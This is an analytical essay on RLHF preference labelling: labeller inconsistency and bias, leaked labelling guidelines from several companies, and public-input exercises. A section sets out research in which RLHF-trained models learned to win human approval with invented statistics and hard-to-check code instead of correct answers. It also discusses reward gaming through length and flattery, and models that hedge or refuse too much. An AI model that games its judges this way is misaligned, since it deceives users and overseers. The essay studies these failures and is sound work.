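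In PluriHarms, three of the seven pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The average ratings for the two versions were 80 and 65, so more labellers would not have removed the effect of the wording. In another pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

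The paper's most quoted result is the effect of removing inconsistent labellers, whom Ghafouri and colleagues identify with a different measure. They sort prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then compare how much each person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent labellers "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts" and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points.

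Both numbers seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. To count flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers and took the majority vote. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure appears to come from adding the two counts together. Li and colleagues also chose prompts so that nearly two-thirds would fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can easily change a majority.

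A more basic problem with this measure is that no labeller rates the same prompt twice. The prompts within a theme range from mild to severe, so a labeller who judges each one on its details may give more varied ratings than one who reacts only to the topic. The more careful labeller would then count as inconsistent. This could also explain why "inconsistent" labellers look more lenient, since they may be giving low ratings to the mild prompts.

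Even so, a supplier can't fix inconsistency by recruiting a different kind of person, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent people were. Repeating some items is more practical. By the paper's estimate, a developer who spends $5,000 on labels could repeat 5% of them for $250, which would identify people who answer at random. It is still unknown, according to the paper, whether filtering on these checks produces a better reward model.

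It is also unclear how far the results apply to preference labels, because both datasets record scores for single items. A person whose idea of what "70" means changes from day to day may still choose the same answer when comparing two. The paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Its argument is strongest for close calls about values, where some disagreement also reflects real differences between people.

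### Errors that labellers share

Lambert lists several biases that many labellers share. They tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, strong openings, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds confidence to the list, since labellers may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

A mild bias can have a large effect because training reinforces it repeatedly. Suppose that when one of two equally good answers is twice as long as the other, labellers choose it 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a gap of about 0.4 between the reward scores. If the reward model applies the same bonus to every doubling, a chatbot that makes its answers eight times as long gains 1.2 points, as much as it would gain from an improvement that led 77% of labellers to prefer its answer.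 The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this but doesn't remove the incentive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case from 2023 in which a model trained with a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes produced longer and worse answers.

Developers can correct for length and formatting fairly easily, because a computer can measure both. Confidence and flattery are harder to correct for, because the developer has to know whether a confident answer is true or agreement is deserved. The textbook suggests fact-checking and expert labellers. Another idea, which Lambert credits to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, so that the judge isn't the person being flattered. This makes long conversations difficult to collect, because someone has to choose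 an answer before the conversation can continue.

Guidelines may also help. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), labellers were told to focus on substance and wrote down reasons for their choices. A language model classified these reasons and found that only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to flattery. The paper takes this as a sign that the instructions worked, but people don't always know what swayed them. A labeller who liked an answer because it was long would probably write that it was more complete.

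### Labels that come from a chatbot

Some labellers also get help from chatbots, as the retail specialist at Mercor admitted doing with her prompts. The best-known measurement is from 2023, when Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure is old and comes from a writing task, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort, so it can't be applied to people who only choose between two answers.

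Chatbot use is also harder to detect in preference labelling than in summary writing, because a click on "A" has no style for a detector to look for. Checking how often labellers agree won't reveal the problem and may hide it. In *TaP*, AI models labelling the same samples agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. If half of a supplier's labellers began pasting their tasks into a chatbot, agreement would probably rise, and the buyer might conclude that quality had improved. Asking for written reasons doesn't solve the problem either, because a chatbot can write those too.

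### Training a model to please fallible judges

Imprecise labels alone would only make a chatbot somewhat worse. RLHF also raises a safety concern because it makes approval the target. A model can raise its score by giving better answers or by making bad answers harder to recognise, and if labellers couldn't tell the difference, their labels won't train the reward model to separate the two.

Wen and colleagues tested this with time-limited human judges. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, using reward models for the reading task and a simple automatic check for the programs. Then 35 Upwork freelancers judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten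 minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct judgements.

After training, the judges approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, while its correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the rate rose from 30% to 48%. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, since the judges spent as much time as before or slightly more. The trained models invented statistics that people found convincing and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests a student had time to try.

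Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind an experiment that had looked like good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They presented their findings at the machine learning conference ICLR in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and training could only reward it for sounding right. When they reran the training, their model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

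The three then repaired the setup by giving both models the full passage, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying around 50%. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one feature of the setup. Their own evidence is also partial, because they reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also found cut-off prompts for about a third of the problems in the programming task, but don't expect this to explain most of the effect there.

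*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the design by saying that many companies shorten inputs in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point fairly describes some labelling work, but it is a weaker defence of the paper, which presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

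The two sets of results suggest that the outcome depends on whether the judge can check the answer and whether the model can get it right. Suppose judges accept 90% of correct answers and, as in the reading task, 41% of plain wrong answers and 65% of persuasive wrong ones. A model that starts with plain wrong answers gains 49 percentage points of approval if it learns to answer correctly, and 24 if it only learns to argue well. On questions the model can't answer correctly, it can gain approval only by being more persuasive, and those are often the questions that labellers find hardest to check.

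The problem could therefore grow as developers ask models to do harder work. A developer who sees approval rising may also be unable to find the fault by reading a few examples because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the developer is another human judge with limited time.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the underlying incentive. They say it has already caused trouble in production systems, but they attribute that to training on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid labelling. Paid labellers have guidelines, and a supplier can give them sources and enough time to check a claim, whereas users who click on the answer they prefer don't have to check anything.

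## Whose judgement is a label supposed to express?

Counting errors in labels only makes sense if there is a right answer to compare the labels with. When two labellers disagree about whether a model's response is harmful, a developer could compare their labels with its own opinion, with the facts, or with what the public thinks. Developers rarely say which they have in mind.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out three possible roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgement by choosing as the designers would have if they had had time to read every pair. They may supply evidence, either about facts (is this medication dose correct?) or about community standards (do people find this expression offensive?). Or they may have authority, which gives the developer a reason to follow their choice even when it thinks they chose badly, much as a losing candidate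 accepts an election result.

According to Coyne, no single labeller has authority in this sense. To have it, a group of labellers must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably has to agree to let them decide. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| What the label expresses | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
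|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with one another | Majority |
| Facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare labellers with one another | Majority |
| Community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
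| The public's decision | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

The usual quality checks suit only the first two rows. If 16% of people find a joke offensive, a developer studying community standards needs to know about them. A supplier that removes those labellers for disagreeing with the rest will report higher agreement even though it has made the data worse. Majority votes have the same limit, since they correct mistakes only when labellers are all looking for the same answer.

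### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of their labellers

OpenAI was unusually direct about this in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which included a section on whom the model was being aligned to. The researchers listed the labellers, who were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and the customers whose prompts they used. They also listed themselves, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the group leaned towards the company's own contacts. The researchers didn't claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

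Coyne classes this as extension. The researchers tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, and Coyne reports a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. They also had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore prefer one answer in training and the other in the evaluation without changing their mind.

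The model seems to have learned some of the researchers' preferences. The researchers told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why the model hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

However, OpenAI's instructions also relied on labellers' own preferences. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, labellers had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Coyne argues that with mixed instructions like these, some labellers guess at company policy, some apply their own idea of harm, and others think about what most people would accept. All 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions were clear, but they may still have interpreted them differently.

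The screening may also have made little difference to ordinary tasks. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did (77% against 73%). Both groups ranked the models in much the same way. They were judging which model generally writes better answers, so we can't tell from this whether screening mattered for the sensitive cases it was meant for.

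In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The team was testing a training method and didn't want to define the terms. It chose workers for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, without checking whether they agreed with Anthropic. The team hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

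Coyne reads this as the evidence model, since Anthropic was looking for people with good judgement of their own. But when the researchers reviewed their workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If one of them had an odd idea of what counts as harmful, it could affect thousands of labels. The researchers recruited mainly US-based workers there, and their spot checks suggested that a wider, international group produced worse data. The workers were also unreliable on facts. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

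Coyne's criticism of both companies for mixing roles is a little harsh. Coyne objects that OpenAI tested applicants on how well they could spot speech that would offend various groups, which looks like a search for independent evidence. But Coyne also accepts that designers may themselves want to follow some outside standard. If OpenAI's researchers wanted to know what other groups find harmful, hiring people who could tell them was consistent with extending the researchers' judgement. Coyne also objects that Anthropic diluted its workers' judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. Bai and colleagues, however, describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

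### One refusal, judged three ways

Coyne's example of a political dispute is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. Suppose answer A says that Joe Biden won, answer B politely declines to take a position, and 60 out of 100 labellers choose A while 40 choose B.

If labellers are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the developer only has to check its own policy. If that policy is to stay out of such disputes, the 60 labels for A are mistakes. The developer would rewrite the guidelines, correct the labels, and perhaps drop the labellers who keep choosing A.

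If the labels are evidence about facts, they can help to establish that A is accurate, which is a strong reason to prefer it, especially since declining might suggest that the result is still in doubt. That reason is not quite decisive, because a developer could accept that Biden won and still not want its product to discuss elections. If the labels are evidence about community standards, the useful finding is the 60–40 split. The developer learns that a large minority would rather the chatbot declined to answer, and can decide how to respond.

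If the labellers have authority, the developer has to follow the majority, even if it expects complaints, and let the chatbot answer. But the 100 people would have to represent the public, and it is unclear which public. American voters have the most at stake in how a chatbot describes their election, but people in many other countries use the same chatbot.

Coyne recommends authority here because a decision about when a chatbot stays silent on politics affects the whole community. I think that's the right kind of reason, but the election is a poor example of it.

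If 60 of the labellers had chosen B, the majority would be telling the chatbot to withhold a well-established fact. The recommendation is easier to accept for questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a chatbot should offer an opinion on abortion.

Keeping the percentages, as the table suggests for community standards, is also hard. Even if the reward model accurately records a divided public, the chatbot can still give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. A 60–40 split in favour of answer A over answer B corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between their reward scores. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, which would raise that percentage further.

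### Why authority and extension conflict

A developer might want labellers both to represent the public and to follow company policy. Coyne argues that they can't do both. Their authority to represent the public depends on being independent of the designers, but getting them to follow company policy involves choosing people who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples, and overruling them when they differ.

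In the election example, suppose the 100 labellers are a perfect sample of a public that favours answering by 60 to 40, and the developer wants the chatbot to decline. If the developer removes everyone whose label conflicts with its own, the 40 who remain all choose B, the response that declines. The developer could then truthfully say that it had recruited a representative sample and that the final labels were unanimous.

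Coyne calls this risk "responsibility laundering", adapting an idea from Rubel, Castro and Pham. A developer presents its labels as the views of experts or the public but keeps control of the result. If the model then does harm, those people seem partly to blame, although they never had the power to decide. Coyne doesn't accuse a particular company of doing this on purpose. The criticism fits loose claims about aligning models with "human values" when the labels come from a few dozen contractors. It wouldn't fit the InstructGPT paper, which openly names its researchers' preferences.

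A representative group could have the authority to decide on the principles, and labellers or an AI model could then apply them to individual answers. The labellers would be extending the public's judgement instead of the company's. This is also much cheaper than having a representative jury compare the answers itself. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, so a jury of 12 judging one pair of answers for each would have to make nearly 400,000 judgements.

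### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers couldn't balance it by race. They also left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial with them had produced poor data.

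Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, a platform for online deliberation, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too unclear, which left 275. For example, they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a written principle couldn't give the model any means of doing so.

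*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule.

That is only partly fair. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, it would score 0.72 and fall just short. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed, it would score only 0.475, even with the support of about 80% of all participants. The method therefore protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group.

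The researchers set the threshold so that the public's list contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list. They then trained two models that differed only in which list they used. Both were trained with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers against written principles, replacing human labels for harmlessness. Both models used the same human labels for helpfulness, so the public had no say in that part.

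The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models were about equally good at language and maths, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

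On political opinion questions, though, the public's model declined more often. Huang and colleagues think its principles about impartiality are the likely cause. The participants asked for impartiality, and training turned this into more refusals on opinions and fewer on matters of evidence. They never voted on whether a chatbot should refuse a particular political question, and although many of them might approve of the result, nobody asked them afterwards. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, and much of the disagreement about values is over such conflicts.

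OpenAI has also looked for public input, funding ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and suggested that other forms of participation might have to come from outside the technology industry.

OpenAI ran a larger exercise of its own on the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, and reported it in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. All participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

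OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% probably overstates support for the Spec itself, because some of the agreement could come from the model's earlier training on human preference data.

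A researcher and an automated process each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed some, and set the rest aside on principle or because they weren't practical. Changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed from the start. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

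By Coyne's criteria, the survey was evidence of what people prefer but gave them no authority, because the sample wasn't representative and OpenAI kept the final decision. OpenAI was open about the review and listed legitimacy among the project's limitations, so a charge of laundering is hard to sustain. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says such mechanisms help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, and a survey doesn't give humanity much control if the company can set aside its results.

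### The case for leaving the decision to developers

Some people would say OpenAI was right to keep the final decision. A company has an interest in how its product speaks, and Coyne accepts that this favours extension for matters such as tone. If the company decides, it is also clear who should answer for any harm. Ordinary paid labellers have no mandate to take over that responsibility. Suppliers choose them for their skills, price and availability, and can remove them for disagreeing.

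A representative panel would avoid the problem of the mandate, but *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) argues against broad public participation in decisions about AI more generally. One of its five objections is that there is no demand for legitimacy that such participation would meet. This objection is convincing for tone, because a user who dislikes a cheerful chatbot can choose another. It is less convincing when a government office uses a model to make decisions about people, or when a few companies set the defaults for how most people get political information.

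Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. Parliaments can pass laws on privacy or dangerous content, but they are less suited to deciding which of two lawful answers about abortion is better, and many people would object to a government making that choice. Companies will therefore make some of these decisions unless someone else does.

Another objection is that participation uses resources and so creates injustices of its own. Having the public vote on principles instead of individual labels uses fewer, but still favours people with time to take part. Both exercises also left people out, one by requiring English and the other by requiring some familiarity with AI.

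The two exercises give more support to Himmelreich's charge of moral short-sightedness. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers in isolation. They might, for example, have approved of erotica without thinking about children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without considering the effect of a campaign sending out millions. Longer deliberation might help, but it would cost more.

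Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. The public's model in Huang and colleagues' experiment was less biased, with a large drop in bias about disability, which is some evidence against this argument. But a developer could have added a principle about disability without consulting anyone, so the result is better evidence for including the principle than for holding a vote.

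Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. The practical disagreement may be smaller than the titles suggest, since Himmelreich also wants more democracy, in the administrative and executive bodies that make collective decisions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, take a similar position. They worry that direct participation would be expensive and burden citizens heavily, so they propose indirect democratic oversight and suggest that AI systems could make it easier for people to contest decisions and seek redress.

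For most preference labels, it seems more realistic for developers to decide, say that the decision was theirs, and answer to institutions that can overrule them. Representative panels would be worth their cost for a small number of disputed defaults, such as when to refuse a political question, provided the developer commits, before seeing the result, to following it. But nobody can hold a developer to account for its judgement without knowing what it told its labellers to reward, and outsiders seldom see those guidelines unless they leak.

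## Who writes the rules that labellers follow?

Usually a developer writes the guidelines or agrees on them with a supplier, and the supplier trains labellers to apply them. Labellers can refer hard cases to someone more senior if anyone is available to answer. OpenAI's researchers were available for InstructGPT, but the team leaders on Victoria's project mostly were not.

Between December 2024 and September 2025, journalists reported on six sets of instructions that companies had not meant to publish. Four came from developers (Google, xAI, Meta and Apple) and two from the supplier Surge AI. The instructions cover more than preference labels, since some workers were writing answers or rating them one at a time. Meta's rules applied to its own staff and to contractors.

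### Rules from the developer

In August 2025, Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also make up a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it said the story was untrue.

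Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the new version. A day after the Reuters report, US senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025).

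If Stone is right, Meta's general policy prohibited content that sexualises children, but its working document allowed some of it. A contractor who followed the working document, which the legal department had approved, would have broken the policy. In such a conflict, the working document probably influences labels more, because labellers can match a new case to its examples more easily than to a general statement.

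xAI employs its own labellers, whom it calls tutors, so no supplier stands between its rules and the labels. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, from February 2025, draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a training document with ten priorities for rating answers from xAI's chatbot, Grok, such as being unbiased and not following popular narratives uncritically. xAI also gave them sample answers with verdicts. For instance, the right answer to whether white people can be affected by racism was "a hard yes", and an answer about how racism affects marginalised groups counted as a violation.

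xAI did not respond to Business Insider. Four workers thought its methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one of them suspected that the training process also filtered out tutors with left-leaning views. Another worker, who had done similar jobs before, said it was "just very normal work". Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies like OpenAI and Meta train chatbots on polarising issues, though he would be surprised if others gave such instructions. xAI's rules may therefore be unusual, but there is not much to compare them with.

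In September 2025, Politico compared two versions of the guidelines that about 200 people at TransPerfect, a subcontractor in Barcelona, used to evaluate Apple's AI system. The newer version, dated March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office, called for more care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines, according to MobileSyrup (2025). Apple denied the report (9to5Mac, *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*), and TransPerfect also denied any change in policy. AppleInsider considers the political reading unfair but notes that neither company denied updating the guidelines regularly. These accounts are compatible, because a developer can start telling labellers to treat vaccines as controversial without changing any policy, and some labels will still differ as a result.

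Raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic assess answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, for qualities such as truthfulness. They could previously skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Android Authority. In December 2024, TechCrunch found that Google had told them to stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge and to rate at least part of them. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* describes the resulting worry that Gemini could become less accurate on subjects such as healthcare.

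The new rule contains no opinion about medicine or politics, but it can still change which answers get high ratings, because raters who can't check the dose in an answer about a drug will probably judge the answer by how clear and polite it is.

### Rules from the supplier

On 23 July 2025, Business Insider reported on a Surge AI spreadsheet listing websites its workers could and could not use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. The project involved making the models sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. The approved list had more than 120 sites, including ten US universities, and covered medicine, law and finance (Price, 2025, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*). More than 50 other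 sites were off limits, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit and Stanford University.

Anthropic said that Surge had created the list "without our involvement" and that it had first learned of the list that day. Surge declined to comment on this point. Only Anthropic's word supports the claim that it was buying work without knowing one of the rules behind it, but nothing in the reporting contradicts this.

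Nobody has explained why Surge chose these sites. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* suggests licensing or copyright as the reason, since Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. That explanation is incomplete, because many of the approved sites restrict their content too. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic for such use. A political motive fits even less well, because Harvard and Bloomberg are on one list and Stanford and The Wall Street Journal are on the other.

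A supplier's list of permitted sources can affect a model's values even if the supplier drew it up for legal reasons. For example, a worker writing an answer about living with a chronic illness who can consult the Mayo Clinic but not Reddit will find plenty about treatment and much less about how patients cope day to day. The model then gets more examples of clinical advice, although nobody decided that clinical advice was better.

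Eight days earlier, Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) had reported on an 83-page document from Surge called "Updated Safety Guidance". Surge told labellers that most of its changes let chatbots do more than before. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could explain in general terms "how do people break into office buildings?" It could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people but had to refuse to write an essay about them pushing an agenda. It could never give medical advice and had to send the user to a professional.

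Surge replied that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". The document's age is hard to reconcile with its last update, on 16 July 2024, only a year before Inc.'s report. It may have been for internal research, although Surge addressed it to data workers and explained how the rules had changed. Google and OpenAI were among Surge's customers, but Inc. did not connect the document to any customer. The document is evidence that a supplier drafts detailed rules about what chatbots may say, but it is unknown whether any customer received labels made under those rules.

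Surge told labellers that claims of AI taking over the world were not dangerous content and should go under "Unrelated to Safety". Inc. reads this as a sign that Surge isn't worried about superintelligent AI, and Thomas Le Bonniec, the researcher who interviewed Outlier workers, sees a "techno-solutionist" attitude in it. A simpler explanation is that Surge was sorting chatbot answers by whether they could help someone cause harm, and a discussion of AI takeover usually can't. But the instruction as reported makes no exception for a model that talks about its own intention to take over, so a labeller who followed it literally would file that answer as unrelated to safety too.

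### What the rules leave to the labeller

Even 83 pages of rules leave some decisions to labellers' own judgement. Surge warned labellers that if they marked something unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This made their own opinions a check on whether they had understood the rules. xAI told tutors to reject answers claiming that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not", so tutors had to decide when that was the case.

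Meta's standards defined what was acceptable, and Meta noted in the document that this was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A labeller who has to pick the better of two answers can use such a rule to reject an unacceptable one, but not to choose between two acceptable ones.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this room for choice "discretion", a term they borrow from legal theory. A judge has discretion when the law is vague or two principles conflict, and labellers are often in the same position. In the paper's example, a user tells a chatbot about feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. The chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. Labellers can claim to be following these rules whether they prefer a reassuring answer because they care most about avoiding anxiety, or one that mentions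 serious causes because they care most about accuracy.

To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues take a pair of answers and ask, for each principle separately, which answer follows it better. Either answer can win, or neither. The pair then falls into one of these groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the labeller has no discretion.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other, so the labeller has to decide which matter more.
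- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer, so the labeller can choose for any reason.

In consensus cases, the researchers measure how often the labeller picks the answer that the principles oppose, and call this rate arbitrariness. In conflicts, they measure how often each principle wins. If avoiding harm and being helpful favour different answers in 200 pairs, and the labeller picks the less harmful answer in 150 of them, avoiding harm wins 75% of the time. The researchers turn these win rates into a score for each principle, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to labellers' choices, so a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores.

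Finally, they rank the principles by score and compare different judges' rankings using discrepancy, the share of pairs of principles that two judges put in opposite orders. Discrepancy is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

They applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 statements from the *Collective Constitutional AI* project and had GPT-4o judge which answer followed each one better. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of answer pairs. In Anthropic's data, the principles with the most weight were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as one would expect from labellers asked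 to choose the less harmful answer.

| Judge | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy with human labels, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with human labels, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
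| Llama 3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

Buyl and colleagues conclude that labellers often use their power arbitrarily, and they compare current practice to a kangaroo court. That language is too strong for a 28.9% disagreement rate. Anthropic's crowdworkers never saw the 21 principles, so they can't have disregarded them. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and if it picked the wrong answer in 10% of consensus cases, independently of the labellers, the labellers' own error rate would be about 24%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers implies a similar error rate of nearly a quarter. Much of what the paper calls arbitrariness could therefore be ordinary labelling error.

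The reward models ordered about 80 to 86% of pairs of principles the same way as the human labels did. Training on labellers' choices between answers can therefore teach a reward model a ranking of principles that no one wrote down.

The paper also reports that RLHF did not pass this ranking on to the chatbots, since neither Llama 3 nor Mistral moved closer to the human labels. But the researchers measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, whereas RLHF trains a chatbot to write answers. A chatbot could learn to write safer answers without getting better at judging answers it didn't write. Even before RLHF, Mistral's arbitrariness was 8% on one dataset and nearly 59% on the other, so the method may not be measuring stable priorities in these models at all.

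Writing more rules won't eliminate labellers' discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts between principles. Removing or narrowing principles has the opposite effect. Courts have the same problem, but judges have to give reasons and a higher court can overrule them. A preference label usually records only the choice, so a developer can't tell whether a labeller weighed two principles carefully or just liked the shorter answer.

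### From a rule to a released model

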